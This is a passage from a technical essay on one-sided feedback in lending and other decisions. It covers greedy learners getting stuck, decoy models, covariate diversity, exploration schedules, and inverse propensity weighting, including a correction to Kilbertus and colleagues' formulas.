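A lender with a very large margin will almost certainly never stop, because the margin tends to rise. So as N grows, s(N − 1), s(N) and s(N + 1) all approach 1, and the equation becomes 0.8 · [1 − s(0)] = 0.4, which gives s(0) = 1/2. Even though every loan in this market is worth making, the lender stops forever with probability one half.

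Actuaries know this calculation from ruin theory, in which an insurer collects a premium of 1 each period, pays random claims, and fails when its capital drops below zero. A default corresponds to a claim of 3, which leaves a net loss of 2 after the premium. *First passage problems for upwards skip-free random walks via the Φ,W,Z paradigm* (Avram and Vidmar, 2017) gives a general formula for the chance of survival from zero capital, which is the difference between 1 and the average claim, divided by the probability of no claim. Here that is (1 − 0.6)/0.8, again one half.

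If the true repayment rate p is above two thirds, the same argument gives a stopping probability of 2(1 − p)/p. In band A, where p is 95%, this is still about 10.5%. The probability approaches 1 as p falls toward the break-even rate, but the lender loses little by stopping there.

Most of the risk that the lender stops lending comes early. It stops after its first or second loan with probability 36%, and within ten loans with probability 46%. If it gets through the first ten, it has usually built up enough margin to keep lending after a few defaults.

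The order in which people apply can determine whether the lender stops early. Suppose exactly 80 of 100 applicants would repay, and they apply in random order. *Ruin probability for discrete risk processes* (Geček Tuđen, 2017) proves a version of the ballot theorem, a result about vote counts, for walks that rise by at most 1 per step. It implies that the lender gets through all 100 applicants in 41/81 of the possible orders. In the other 49%, the lender stops partway through a group whose overall record would have convinced it to carry on.

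A more optimistic prior gives the lender a larger margin at the start. The equation for s(x) gives the other values one by one, starting with s(1) = s(0)/0.8 = 0.625.

| Prior | Estimate before any loans | Starting margin | Chance of stopping forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,1) | 66.7% | 0 | 50% |
| Beta(3,1) | 75% | 1 | 37.5% |
| Beta(4,1) | 80% | 2 | 21.9% |
| Beta(5,1) | 83.3% | 3 | 14.8% |

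The lender with the Beta(4,1) prior starts with exactly the right estimate, but more than a fifth of the time it still ends up wrongly rejecting the band. Even a starting estimate that is too high does not rule out this error. The risk also depends on how much imaginary evidence supports the estimate. A Beta(40,10) prior also has a mean of 80%, but it gives the lender a starting margin of 20 and lowers the risk to less than one in ten thousand. However, a lender with a prior that firm would also take much longer to notice if the band were a bad one.

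These lenders are worse off than many greedy learners because they have nobody else to learn from. Slivkins and colleagues work out the general conditions under which a greedy learner gets stuck.

### Looking further ahead than the next loan

In a footnote to his thesis, Kilbertus writes that the failures he describes concern simple point predictions, and that predictions with proper uncertainty estimates may not have the same problem. The Beta lender shows that having such an estimate isn't enough. It always has a full probability distribution over the repayment rate, but its decisions depend only on the mean.

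Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out what a lender in this position should do if it also values what it learns. The setting is the same, except that future gains count for less, by a factor γ per applicant. If n is the number of outcomes so far, imaginary ones included, and p̂ is the current estimate, then the value of the lender's position is

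V(n, p̂) = max{ 0, p̂ − c + γ · (expected value of the position after one more loan) }

The zero represents rejecting, which leaves the lender's information unchanged. So once rejecting is the best choice, it remains the best choice forever, and the lender only has to decide when to stop lending. With γ = 0, the formula describes the greedy lender.

Wei proves that the best policy is a cutoff on p̂ that starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. So the lender should be lenient early, when it learns the most from each loan, and become stricter later.

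If the Beta(2,1) lender's first borrower defaults, its estimate falls to 50% and the greedy lender quits. With γ = 0.99, a crude alternative is to make ten more loans whatever happens, then continue only if the estimate has recovered to at least two thirds. By the lender's own beliefs, the ten loans lose about 1.6 units in total. The estimate has a one in five chance of recovering, and the later loans bring in about 1.8 units averaged over all cases. The plan therefore has a positive expected value, so quitting after one default is a mistake even for a lender that doesn't know the true rate.

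Even the best discounted policy sometimes stops in markets where it should have continued. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves a related result for a decision-maker who follows an optimal forward-looking strategy and faces a risk worth taking. This person either experiments forever and ends up with an accurate estimate of the bad outcome's probability, or stops and overestimates it. The greedy lenders follow the same pattern. Those that continue learn that the default rate is 20%, while those that stop estimate it at between a third and a half.

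However, Wei proves that if the lender doesn't discount the future and cares only about its average gain over an unlimited number of applicants, the best policies accept people with positive probability whatever the lender currently believes. A finite number of bad loans doesn't change an average over infinitely many applicants, but wrongly rejecting everyone from some point on lowers it. No real lender has an infinite horizon, but a large one that expects to stay in business for decades may be closer to this case than to the greedy one.

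### Accepting every n-th rejected applicant

The trap depends on the lender getting no data after it stops lending. Kilbertus and colleagues mention that making a favourable decision in every n-th case is a simple way to prevent this, and it doesn't require randomness.

Suppose the lender accepts every twentieth applicant whom it would otherwise reject. The number of loans then grows without limit, whatever the lender believes. By the law of large numbers, its estimate approaches 80%, so the estimate eventually stays above two thirds and the lender accepts everyone. Proposition 2 no longer rules out correction, because each trial loan adds evidence about people the current rule rejects, and an updated rule eventually accepts them.

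The recovery is fairly quick. When the margin falls below 0, it is equally likely to land on −1 or −2. It rises by an average of 0.4 per loan, so getting back to 0 takes an average of 2.5 loans from −1 and 5 loans from −2. The margin can fall below 0 more than once, but it does so an average of once per lender, counting lenders whose margin never does. The expected number of trial loans is therefore 3.75. While waiting for them, the lender wrongly rejects about 71 people and forgoes about 9.5 units. Without trial loans, it has an even chance of losing 133 units per thousand applicants for as long as it stays in business.

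The scheme also works when the lender starts with a much worse estimate. A lender with a Beta(1,9) prior expects only one applicant in ten to repay, and if it is greedy, it never makes a loan. If it instead accepts every twentieth applicant, it needs an average of 42.5 trial loans, or 850 applicants, before it judges applicants worth accepting.

A fixed schedule has to reach every kind of applicant, so a lender with several bands should either count rejections separately in each band or make sure that the order of applications is unrelated to band. The lender also can't know beforehand which bands will be worth lending to. In band C, where half the borrowers default, the lender following the same schedule keeps making about 50 loans per thousand applicants and loses roughly 8 units on them.

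## When a learner that never explores finds the best rule anyway

A greedy lender avoids the cost of trial loans and sometimes still finds the best rule. Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly when this happens for a learner that chooses among a finite number of models.

### Self-identifiability and decoys

In the basic setting, a learner repeatedly picks one of K actions. Each action has a fixed average reward, but individual rewards vary randomly. The learner has a finite list of models, each of which gives an average reward for every action, and one of these models is true. After collecting some warm-up data, the learner repeatedly finds the model that best fits all the rewards so far, takes that model's best action, and adds the resulting reward to its data.

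Suppose the learner takes an inferior action so often that it knows the action's average reward exactly. If the action is also inferior under every model on the list that predicts this average, a greedy learner will switch to another action. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem "self-identifiable" if every inferior action meets this condition. Otherwise, the list contains what they call a decoy, a false model whose optimal action is inferior in reality but earns exactly what the model predicts, so taking that action never exposes the error.

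Their Theorem 3 shows that if there is no decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds grows no faster than log t, whatever the warm-up data. It also shows that if there is a decoy and the warm-up consists of one sample of each action, the learner has a positive probability of taking the decoy's action in every later round, and its expected regret grows in proportion to t.

The proof of the first half relies on the list being finite, which guarantees a smallest gap, Γ, between an action's true average reward and any different value that some model gives it. Once the learner has taken an inferior action often enough, the observed average is almost certainly within Γ/2 of the truth, and any model with a different value for this action fits the data worse than the true model does. The best-fitting model therefore has the right value for the action. By self-identifiability, the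 action is inferior under that model, so the learner doesn't take it again.

The second half requires two independent events, each with positive probability. The warm-up samples of the other actions must land close to what the decoy predicts, and the running average for the decoy's own action must stay close to its true value forever. If both occur, the decoy remains the best-fitting model and the learner never switches to another.

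The combined probability can be very small. The lower bound in the theorem shrinks exponentially with K/Γ², where Γ is now the gap around the decoy's values. With two actions and a gap of 0.1, K/Γ² is 200, and e⁻²⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁸⁷, though the theorem leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified. The true probability may be much higher than the bound, but a learner "fails" in this theorem's sense whether it goes wrong half the time or almost never.

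Slivkins and colleagues prove that in a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm does well if it avoids actions it has already measured and found inferior. The greedy learner's success on such a problem is therefore weak evidence that it is a good algorithm.

### One type of applicant

The following application of these definitions to lending is not from the paper. The most general version of the theorem allows for an action like rejecting, which has a fixed payoff and reveals nothing. It replaces the best-fitting model with the most likely one, and requires any outcome that is possible under one model to be possible under all of them. For the lender, every model's repayment rate must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 100%.

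Suppose all applicants are alike, so that a model is just a repayment rate, and the break-even rate is two thirds as before.

If the true rate is 80%, the inferior action is to reject, which earns 0. Any model with a rate below two thirds is a decoy, because under it, rejecting is the better action and is predicted to earn 0.

If the true rate is 50%, accepting is the inferior action because it loses 0.167 per loan, while rejecting earns 0. A decoy would have to predict this same loss and still make accepting the better choice, which is impossible. A greedy lender can therefore be permanently wrong only by rejecting.

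For a lender with only two models on its list, 80% and 50%, each repayment multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% model by 1.6, and each default divides them by 2.5. Since 1.6² is 2.56, one default cancels almost exactly two repayments. The lender therefore follows practically the same stopping rule as the Bayesian lender with the Beta(2,1) prior, and after a single trial loan, it also has about an even chance of ending up rejecting everyone. If it makes 100 trial loans before it becomes greedy, the risk falls to roughly 0.1%.

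Outside information can remove the decoys, for example if another bank's experience rules out any rate below 70%. But the theorem assumes the true model is on the list, so a lender that wrongly crosses it off gets no guarantee.

### Applicants who share parameters

With several types of applicant, the lender chooses a rule covering all of them instead of a single action. A decoy is then a false model whose best rule earns, for *every* type of applicant, exactly what the model predicts, even though a better rule exists. Decoys are easy to find if each band has its own repayment rate. For example, a model might be right about bands A and C but put band B's repayment rate at 60%. Its best rule is to accept only band A, and nothing that happens under this rule contradicts the model.

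Now suppose that the repayment rate follows a straight line in the credit score. Band A has a score of 3, band B a score of 2 and band C a score of 0. The true rate is 50% plus 15 points per point of score, which gives 95%, 80% and 50%, as before. A lender that accepts only band A learns one point on this line. Many other lines pass through that point, including a decoy with twice the slope, which puts band B at 65%, just below break-even.

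But suppose half of band A has a score of 3.2 and repays at 98%, while the other half has a score of 2.8 and repays at 92%. Only one line passes through both points. A greedy lender that accepts band A will eventually learn that line, and therefore the repayment rates for bands B and C, without lending to either.

The lender may need many loans to find the best rule. After 100 loans in each half of band A, its prediction for band B has a standard error of about 8.6 percentage points and about a 6% chance of falling below break-even. If it does, the lender wrongly rejects band B, but this mistake is temporary because more loans in band A keep improving the prediction. After 1,000 loans in each half, the standard error falls to 2.7 points.

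One kind of decoy remains, a line that implies nobody is worth lending to, such as a flat line at 60%. A lender that believes it makes no loans and earns exactly the 0 it expects, so the theorem still counts this problem as a failure. A lender with a long record of good loans in band A is very unlikely to believe such a line, but a new lender that starts with a few defaults could.

All of this depends on the line being correct. When the model is wrong, sharing parameters can lead a lender to accept almost everyone, as probably happened in the credit-score simulation, or to keep rejecting people who would repay, as in the two-type example from Valdrighi and colleagues.

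Slivkins and colleagues find a similar contrast between rigid and flexible models. In a linear contextual bandit, every action has d features in each round, and one set of d unknown weights turns these features into an expected reward. There are no decoys if each action's features vary, even slightly, in all d directions and independently of the other actions' features. Decoys can appear when an action has a feature that no other action shares. A learner that underestimates this feature's weight avoids the action, and the results of other actions never correct the estimate.

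In a Lipschitz bandit, the learner knows only a limit on how quickly rewards can change between similar cases. Almost every such problem has a decoy. The paper constructs one by keeping the true rewards for the choices an inferior rule makes and letting all other rewards fall from there as fast as the limit allows.

Neither result applies directly to the lender. The positive result requires the features of every action to vary, but rejecting has no varying features. The negative result uses a construction that lowers the rewards of all the other actions, but the lender knows that rejecting earns 0.

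We can still look for the lender's decoys under a Lipschitz limit on how fast the repayment rate changes with score. Of the people with a score of 2.8, 92% repay. If the rate can fall by at most 30 percentage points per point of score, at least 68% of band B must repay, so the lender knows it should accept band B. If the limit is 32 points or more, band B might be a bad risk, and there is a decoy that accepts only band A.

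This decoy works only because no applicants score between 2 and 2.8. If there were applicants at every score in between, those just below 2.8 would have to repay at nearly 92% under any limit, and rejecting all of them could not be the best rule under a model that obeyed the limit. A decoy's cutoff could then only be at a score where the true repayment rate has fallen to break-even. The exception is again the model under which nobody is worth accepting.

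### Diverse applicants and the constant term

The best-known positive results for greedy learners say that if the cases are diverse enough, they do the exploring by themselves. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a choice between two actions, each with its own unknown weights on a person's features X. Their condition, covariate diversity, is that for some λ₀ > 0 and every direction u,

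λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, and the indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the people on one side of a plane through the origin. The condition therefore requires people on each side of any such plane to differ from one another in every direction. Uniform distributions on a region around the origin satisfy this, and so do features that are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1.

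A greedy learner also divides the population with a plane, giving one action to everyone on one side and the other action to everyone else. Under covariate diversity, each action therefore gets at least a fixed share of people, however wrong the current estimates are, and these people are varied enough for the learner to correct its estimates. Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy learner's regret grows in proportion to log T, where T is the number of people, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

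In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) study a setting where an adversary picks each action's features and random noise then changes them slightly. According to Bastani and colleagues, the greedy learner can achieve the best rate here too, even when the noise is small. In *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) prove a stronger result, that when features are slightly noisy, a greedy learner with a known prior has average regret close to that of the best possible algorithm for the same problem, up to factors that grow only with powers of log T.

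The lack of data from rejections isn't what keeps the theorem of Bastani and colleagues from applying to lending. The lender already knows that rejecting earns 0, so it has to learn only the weights for accepting, and covariate diversity would guarantee it enough varied loans to learn them.

The obstacle is the constant term. A model of lending needs a feature that equals 1 for everybody, because the average applicant may be profitable or unprofitable. If u is −1 on this feature and 0 on the rest, then Xᵀu is −1 for everyone, so nobody is on the required side of the plane and the condition fails. A lender with a low enough estimate of the constant therefore rejects all applicants. Without a constant, this couldn't happen, because a linear model that predicts a loss on a person with features x predicts an equal gain on a person with features −x. Noise in features such as recorded income doesn't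 solve the problem, because the constant stays the same.

*Woodroofe's one-armed bandit problem revisited* (Goldenshluger and Zeevi, 2009) analyses what is probably the simplest case of this kind. Rejecting an applicant earns a known reward of 0. Accepting an applicant with score X earns X − θ plus noise, where θ is unknown but the same for all applicants. The best rule is therefore to accept every applicant whose score is at least θ. Each loan gives information about θ, and so about every applicant, which is a reason to expect greedy learning to be safe here.

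Michael Woodroofe proved in 1979 that the greedy rule is nearly optimal in this problem for a learner that hardly discounts the future, and Sarkar extended the result in 1991. Goldenshluger and Zeevi could not prove that the greedy rule achieves the best rate in their own version. They attribute the difference to the earlier papers' assumption that θ lies in a known interval while scores can take any value. Under that assumption, some applicants score so high that accepting them is right whatever θ is. The greedy learner keeps accepting these applicants and learns θ from them.

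Goldenshluger and Zeevi then simulated a problem without such applicants. Scores were uniform between −1 and 1, θ was 0, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Over 500 runs, the greedy rule had a higher average regret than either of two rules that deviate from it to learn. The greedy rule's regret varied widely between runs, and a large number of very poor runs raised its average.

The trap causes such runs. If the learner starts with a single loan, its estimate of θ has a 16% chance of being above 1. When it is, the learner never makes another loan, because no applicant has a score that high. It then loses 0.25 per applicant, or 500 over the 2,000 applicants in one of the simulations.

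A greedy lender therefore needs a group of applicants whom it would accept under every model it considers plausible, and who differ enough to determine the model's parameters. Under the straight-line model, Band A is such a group if its members have at least two different scores and the lender is already sure that they are good risks.

### Greedy learners in experiments

The same explanation applies to Jiang and colleagues' theorem about a group that shares no features with anyone else, because a model whose only error is to put this group below the cutoff is a decoy. When they simulated their example with 20 features and 10,000 cases, the greedy learner's average loss per round didn't fall over time, but the average loss of a method that accounts for its own uncertainty did. A second greedy learner they considered, which picks the rule with the smallest financial loss on past cases instead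 of fitting a model to the outcomes, can get stuck in the same way.

They then compared the two methods on ten public datasets, including credit approvals, recidivism records and bank marketing. Each learner started with labels for 5% of the cases and afterwards saw labels only for the cases it accepted. They tested two cutoffs per dataset, which gave 20 comparisons. With linear regression, the greedy learner lost more in all 20, and the other method reduced the loss by a median of 29%. With logistic regression, the greedy learner lost more in 17, but the median reduction was only 8%.

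These figures probably make greedy learning look somewhat worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues tuned the other method for each comparison and reported its results under the best setting, whereas a greedy learner has nothing to tune. They also defined the correct decisions by fitting the same type of model to the full dataset, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from using the wrong type of model. A higher total loss can also come from learning slowly, not only from getting stuck.

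Greedy learners did better in other experiments. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bietti and others, in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. Those were standard bandit problems without one-sided feedback, so the results may be weak evidence about lending. Spam filtering is closer to lending, because a user who never sees a blocked message can't report that it was harmless. Jiang and colleagues mention a 2007 finding by Sculley that a simple greedy filter worked better than the classic method of letting some blocked messages through at random.

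### Choosing which insurance claims to investigate

An insurer usually investigates the claims its model rates most likely to be fraudulent. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) ask whether the insurer will learn the true model this way. They call a strategy consistent if the insurer's beliefs eventually concentrate on the true weights of the claim characteristics.

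Revelas and colleagues show that the insurer can use the standard formulas for updating its model, as if it had picked the claims at random, provided that its choices depend only on past data. But correct formulas don't help if the claims it picks are uninformative. They prove that a strategy is consistent if an infinite sequence of its results would determine the weights. They also conjecture that a strategy is consistent if the average of X Xᵀ over the investigated claims approaches a fixed invertible matrix, where X is the vector of a claim's characteristics. This second condition is easier to check.

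In the simulation, each claim has two characteristics between 0 and 1. Both have a true weight of 1, but the insurer starts out believing the weights are about 2 and 1. An insurer that always picks the claim most likely to be fraudulent investigates only claims with both characteristics at 1, so it learns that the weights add up to 2 but can't tell what each one is. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, its estimates settled on the wrong values. A second insurer picked claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, and its estimates settled on the right values.

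A learner can have a good rule without having the right model. The first insurer's weights are wrong, but they do no harm in this example. Both true weights are positive, so the claims with both characteristics at 1 are the most likely to be fraudulent, and the insurer is right to investigate them. The action that is best under its false model is also the best in fact, so the model isn't a decoy.

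A small change to the example makes the error harmful. Suppose the true weights are 2.5 and −0.5, which also add up to 2. The insurer would normally settle on estimates of about 1.5 and 0.5, because its data show only the sum of the weights and it keeps its initial belief that they differ by 1. It would keep investigating claims with both characteristics at 1, 88% of which are fraudulent, and never investigate claims with only the first characteristic, 92% of which are fraudulent.

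### What a lender can check

A lender can check some of these conditions using its own records. Bastani and colleagues build one such check into an algorithm called Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and tracks the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX for each action, where the rows of X are now the features of the people who received that action. This number measures how much information the data contain about the least precisely estimated combination of weights. The algorithm stays greedy as long as the number grows in proportion to the number of people seen, and otherwise switches to a standard method that explores. A lender could use the same test as an alarm and decide for itself how to respond. The alarm will go off if everyone the lender accepts has the same score, or if it has stopped lending altogether.

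A more direct approach is to look for a decoy by refitting the lender's model under the restriction that a rejected group doesn't break even, and checking how much worse the fit becomes. If each band has its own repayment rate, the fit to the band A records doesn't get worse. Under the straight-line model with 1,000 loans in each half of band A, the restriction would require a rate for band B nearly five standard errors below the estimate, so the lender could rule it out.

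The lender can also compare the repayment rate just above the cutoff with the break-even rate. If the last people to qualify repay at 92% and the lender needs only 67%, the cutoff can be right only if repayment drops sharply just below it. Without a reason to expect such a drop, the lender should suspect that its rule is too strict.

None of these checks can establish that the model has the right form below the cutoff. Even if a line fits the accepted applicants perfectly, the relationship may not be linear among the rejected ones, and the lender would need outcomes from some of them to find out.

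## Policies that give everyone some chance of acceptance

A lender has to lend to some applicants below its cutoff to learn whether they repay. If it knows how likely each of them was to get a loan, it can also use those loans to estimate what any other rule would have earned.

### What makes a policy exploring

Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy "exploring" if the true distribution of applicants is absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution the policy induces. This means that any set of applicants with zero probability in the policy's data also has zero probability in the population, so every kind of person who applies has some chance of getting a loan.

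A lender that accepts only band A fails this test because it collects no data on bands B and C, which make up two thirds of its applicants. If it also accepts one in ten applicants from B and C, it passes. The definition requires only an acceptance rate above zero for each band, so accepting one in a million would also pass.

The lender could also decide every application by coin toss, which would make its records a random sample of the population. Kilbertus and colleagues consider this unacceptable in practice, since for a court it would mean releasing defendants by coin toss. In the three-band example, the lender would earn 0.042 per applicant this way, less than half the 0.094 it would earn by accepting only band A. Accepting all of band A and a tenth of bands B and C would earn 0.093. Exploration reduces earnings so little here because the gains from band B cover most of the losses from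 band C, but the lender can't know beforehand that they will.

A fixed schedule like the one described earlier also counts as exploring. If the lender accepts every tenth applicant in bands B and C, it can treat 0.1 as their acceptance probability, as long as the order in which people apply is unrelated to whether they repay. That condition could fail if a broker worked out the schedule and put a favoured client in tenth place. Choosing applicants at random avoids this problem because their place in the order doesn't affect whether they are accepted.

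### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose 100 people apply from each band. The lender accepts everyone in band A, and accepts each applicant in bands B and C with probability 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the results match the averages exactly.

| Band | Loans | Repaid | Gain on these loans | Weight | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 28.33 | 1 | 28.33 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 1.33 | 10 | 13.33 |
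| C | 10 | 5 | −1.67 | 10 | −16.67 |

Each applicant in band B had a one in ten chance of getting a loan, so each loan there gets a weight of 10. Each band A loan gets a weight of 1. To estimate the utility of accepting A and B, the lender divides the total weighted gain from those bands, 41.67, by the 300 applicants. The result is 0.139 per applicant, the rule's true utility. The same method also gives the true values for accepting A alone (0.094) and accepting everyone (0.083). When the lender had data only from band A, all three rules had the same score.

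This is inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the probability of acceptance. For any policy π, the estimate is

Û(π) = (1/N) · Σ π(xᵢ)(yᵢ − c) / π₀(xᵢ)

where N is the number of applicants, π₀ is the policy that collected the data, and the sum covers the people it accepted. A person with features x enters the sum with probability π₀(x) and then counts 1/π₀(x) times, so everybody counts once on average. If π₀(x) is zero for some people whom π would accept, no weight can make up for their absence, which is why π₀ has to be exploring.

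The weights matter when the lender's model can't separate the bands. A lender that can treat them separately would still have picked the best rule without the weights, because the loans in band B made a profit and those in band C made a loss. But a lender might, for example, have been accepting 30% of band B and 10% of band C, and now have to accept both bands or neither. It makes 4 units on its 30 loans in band B and loses 1.67 on its 10 loans in band C, so lending to both looks profitable. With the weights, the gain from band B becomes 13.33 and the loss from band C becomes 16.67, so the lender correctly rejects both.

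The method also needs correct acceptance probabilities. If a loan officer overrules the random draw for applicants who make a good impression, the approved borrowers no longer represent the rejected applicants, and the weights amplify the error.

### The missing acceptance rate

Kilbertus and colleagues write the weighted utility as an average over the induced distribution and say that it equals the true utility. But the induced distribution contains only accepted applicants, so averaging over it means dividing by the 120 loans instead of the 300 applicants. For accepting A and B, this gives 0.347. The correct equation includes the acceptance rate of the policy that collected the data:

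U(π) = E[π₀(x)] · E_π₀[ π(x)(y − c) / π₀(x) ]

In the example, the acceptance rate is 120/300 = 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.347 = 0.139. The slip probably arises because the paper defines the induced distribution only up to a constant factor.

The error doesn't change how policies rank by utility. The factor of 0.4 depends on the old policy, not the one being evaluated, so every estimate is too high by the same factor of 2.5.

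It can do more damage when the lender also cares about fairness between two groups. Kilbertus and colleagues then maximise

v(π) = U(π) − (λ/2)(b₀ − b₁)²

where b₀ and b₁ are the shares of each group that the policy accepts, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They estimate these shares by the same kind of weighting, but separately for each group, so each share is off by a factor that depends on that group's old acceptance rate.

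Suppose an old policy accepted 60% of one group and 30% of the other, and a new one accepts half of each, so the true gap is zero. Without the correction, the estimated shares are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, and the lender would penalise a policy that treats the groups equally. A share can't exceed 1, so the second estimate might reveal the error. The estimated gap disappears only if the new policy accepts the groups at the old policy's ratio of two to one, so a penalty meant to remove the disparity would preserve it.

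The lender can easily fix this, because it knows how many people applied from each group. Kilbertus and colleagues used separate test data that included everyone to measure the disparities they report, so the error could have affected how they trained their policies but not how they evaluated them.

### Proposition 4

Their Proposition 1 shows that data from a rule that rejects good applicants can make a bad rule look as good as the best one. By contrast, Proposition 4 shows that if the data come from any exploring policy, the value v(π⋆) of the best rule is the supremum (least upper bound) of the weighted objective over all other exploring policies.

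The proof constructs a series of policies that get closer and closer to the best rule. Policy n accepts everyone whom the best rule accepts, and accepts everyone else with probability 1/n. In the three-band example, it always accepts A and B, accepts C with probability 1/n, and earns

0.139 − 0.056/n

per applicant. This comes to 0.133 for n = 10 and 0.138 for n = 100. As n grows, the loss from accepting people in band C disappears, and the value approaches that of the best rule. With a fairness penalty, the acceptance rates of the groups converge in the same way.

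The proposition as printed also omits the acceptance rate. With the data above and no fairness penalty, its right-hand side would be 0.347. The result holds with the correct equation.

The proposition shows that a lender with an exploring policy can compare all the rules it might use without first trying them, while a greedy lender that accepts only band A can't. The result is about exact averages, so it assumes unlimited data. It also doesn't give the lender a best exploring policy, since one can always improve on policy n by exploring a little less.

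### Learning to decide

Instead of predicting repayment and then applying a cutoff, Kilbertus and colleagues adjust the policy itself, which they call "learning to decide". Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Apply the current policy to N new applicants and record the outcomes of those it accepts.
2. Draw a small random batch from these records.
3. For each record in the batch, draw a decision from the new policy, which starts as a copy of the current one. If the decision is to reject, skip the record.
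4. Otherwise, find the change in the new policy's parameters that would most increase the probability of accepting this person. Multiply it by y − c and divide it by the probability with which the current policy accepted the person.
5. Average these changes and move the parameters a small step in that direction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, then put the new policy into use and return to step 1.

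With c = 2/3, a repaid loan moves the policy towards accepting similar people with a strength of 1/3, and a default moves it away with a strength of 2/3. These effects balance when two thirds of the loans are repaid, which is the break-even rate. This update rule is a version of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, for problems with one decision per case.

The policy needs a form that the algorithm can adjust smoothly. A logistic policy accepts a person with features x with probability

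π_θ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = θ₀ + θ₁x

if x is a single number such as a credit score. The curve is the same one that logistic regression uses, but its output is the probability of getting a loan and not of repaying one. This probability is always above 0, so every logistic policy is exploring. It is also always below 1, so a logistic lender sometimes turns away people it considers excellent risks. Kilbertus and colleagues say that this may seem wasteful. With one-sided feedback, it is entirely wasteful. Rejecting 5% of band A would cost the lender 0.005 per applicant and teach it nothing about any band.

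They therefore also define a semi-logistic policy, which always accepts people with s ≥ 0 and follows the logistic curve for everyone else. It randomises only among people whose chance of acceptance is below one half, because accepting some of them can produce new evidence.

Where the semi-logistic policy accepts people with certainty, a small change in its parameters does not change their probability of acceptance, so loans to them have no effect on the update, however many of them default. A lender that began by accepting everyone with certainty would never change its policy. The update formula also leaves out the effect of moving the boundary at s = 0, where the acceptance probability jumps from one half to one, although Kilbertus calls the formula an unbiased estimate of the gradient in his thesis. The policy still did well in the experiments, presumably because loans to people below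 the boundary were enough to move the boundary.

### Small probabilities and noisy estimates

In the weighted example, exactly eight of the ten loans in band B were repaid. A real lender might have seen only six repaid. Its estimate for accepting A and B would then have been 0.072, below the 0.094 for accepting A alone, and it would have chosen the wrong rule. The chance of six or fewer repayments in ten such loans is 12%.

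Smaller acceptance probabilities make this much worse. With a probability of 0.01, the lender can expect one loan among 100 applicants in band B, and that loan gets a weight of 100. The true utility of accepting A and B is 0.139, but the estimate is 0.206 if the loan is repaid and −0.128 if it isn't. The lender also has a 37% chance of making no loans in band B. The weights remove the bias in the data, but they don't add information. The lender still needs about as many loans in band B as it would if it accepted everyone there, so with a probability of 0.01 it has to wait for a hundred times as many applicants.

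Kilbertus and colleagues name this as one of two drawbacks of learning from a single exploring policy. The other is that the lender may need to collect a lot of data while using a bad policy. They address both by updating the policy in stages. If band B does well at an acceptance probability of 0.1, the next policy might accept 30% of the band, which lowers the weights from 10 to 3.3 and brings in three times as many loans. Each new policy can learn from only the latest round of data or from all rounds so far.

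They also mention three methods that might reduce the noise further, though they don't test them:

- Clipping puts a cap on the weights. With a cap of 20, a loan that should count for 100 people counts for only 20, so the estimate is steadier but understates the role of rarely accepted groups.
- Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of applicants. If 14 of the 100 applicants in band B happen to get loans, the ordinary estimate counts them as 140 people, and dividing by 140 corrects for this.
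- Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction for each applicant and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct the model's errors.

### Experiments with simulated scores

Kilbertus and colleagues compared exploring policies with deterministic rules in two simulated populations. The deterministic learner fitted a logistic regression to the observed outcomes and accepted everyone whose predicted success rate reached c. All the learners used a single score for each person and updated 200 times. The paper reports the median of 30 runs.

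In one population, scores lie between −0.8 and 0.8 and the success rate rises steadily with the score, though not along a logistic curve. The exploring policies found the best cutoff, −0.3, but the deterministic rules did not. Under those rules, the logistic regression fitted high scorers well but received no data from low scorers, so it never corrected its predictions for them.

The other population is harder because its success rate is above c = 0.55 in two separate ranges of scores and below it in between. A policy with a single cutoff can't accept both ranges and reject the people between them. The best it can do is accept everyone from the bottom of the lower range upwards, despite the losses in between. The exploring policies eventually did this. The deterministic rules settled on a cutoff near 5, which only about a tenth of the population exceeds, and never got any data for scores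 of 4 or less.

Accepting a few people just below the cutoff would probably not have improved these rules. Those people were in the dip, so their outcomes would have made the cutoff look correct. The learner needed outcomes from people much further below the cutoff. A policy that gives everyone some chance of acceptance provides those outcomes even if the learner doesn't know where to look.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the deterministic learner was trained to predict outcomes accurately, while the exploring policies were trained to maximise utility directly. When a model has the wrong shape, as in both populations, the most accurate predictions don't always give the most profitable cutoff, even with labels for everyone. Kilbertus and colleagues did not include a learner that explored but still predicted outcomes and applied a cutoff, which would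 have shown how much each difference contributed. The lack of data from low scores is still a convincing explanation for most of the failure, since the deterministic rules rejected a whole range of good applicants.

The simulated learners also had far more data than most lenders could collect. They considered 32,768 people per update in the first population and 4,096 in the second, or about 6.6 million and 820,000 in total.

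### The COMPAS experiment

COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled records of people whom the tool assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. Kilbertus and colleagues used these records to simulate a court that decides whom to release on parole, and set c = 0.6.

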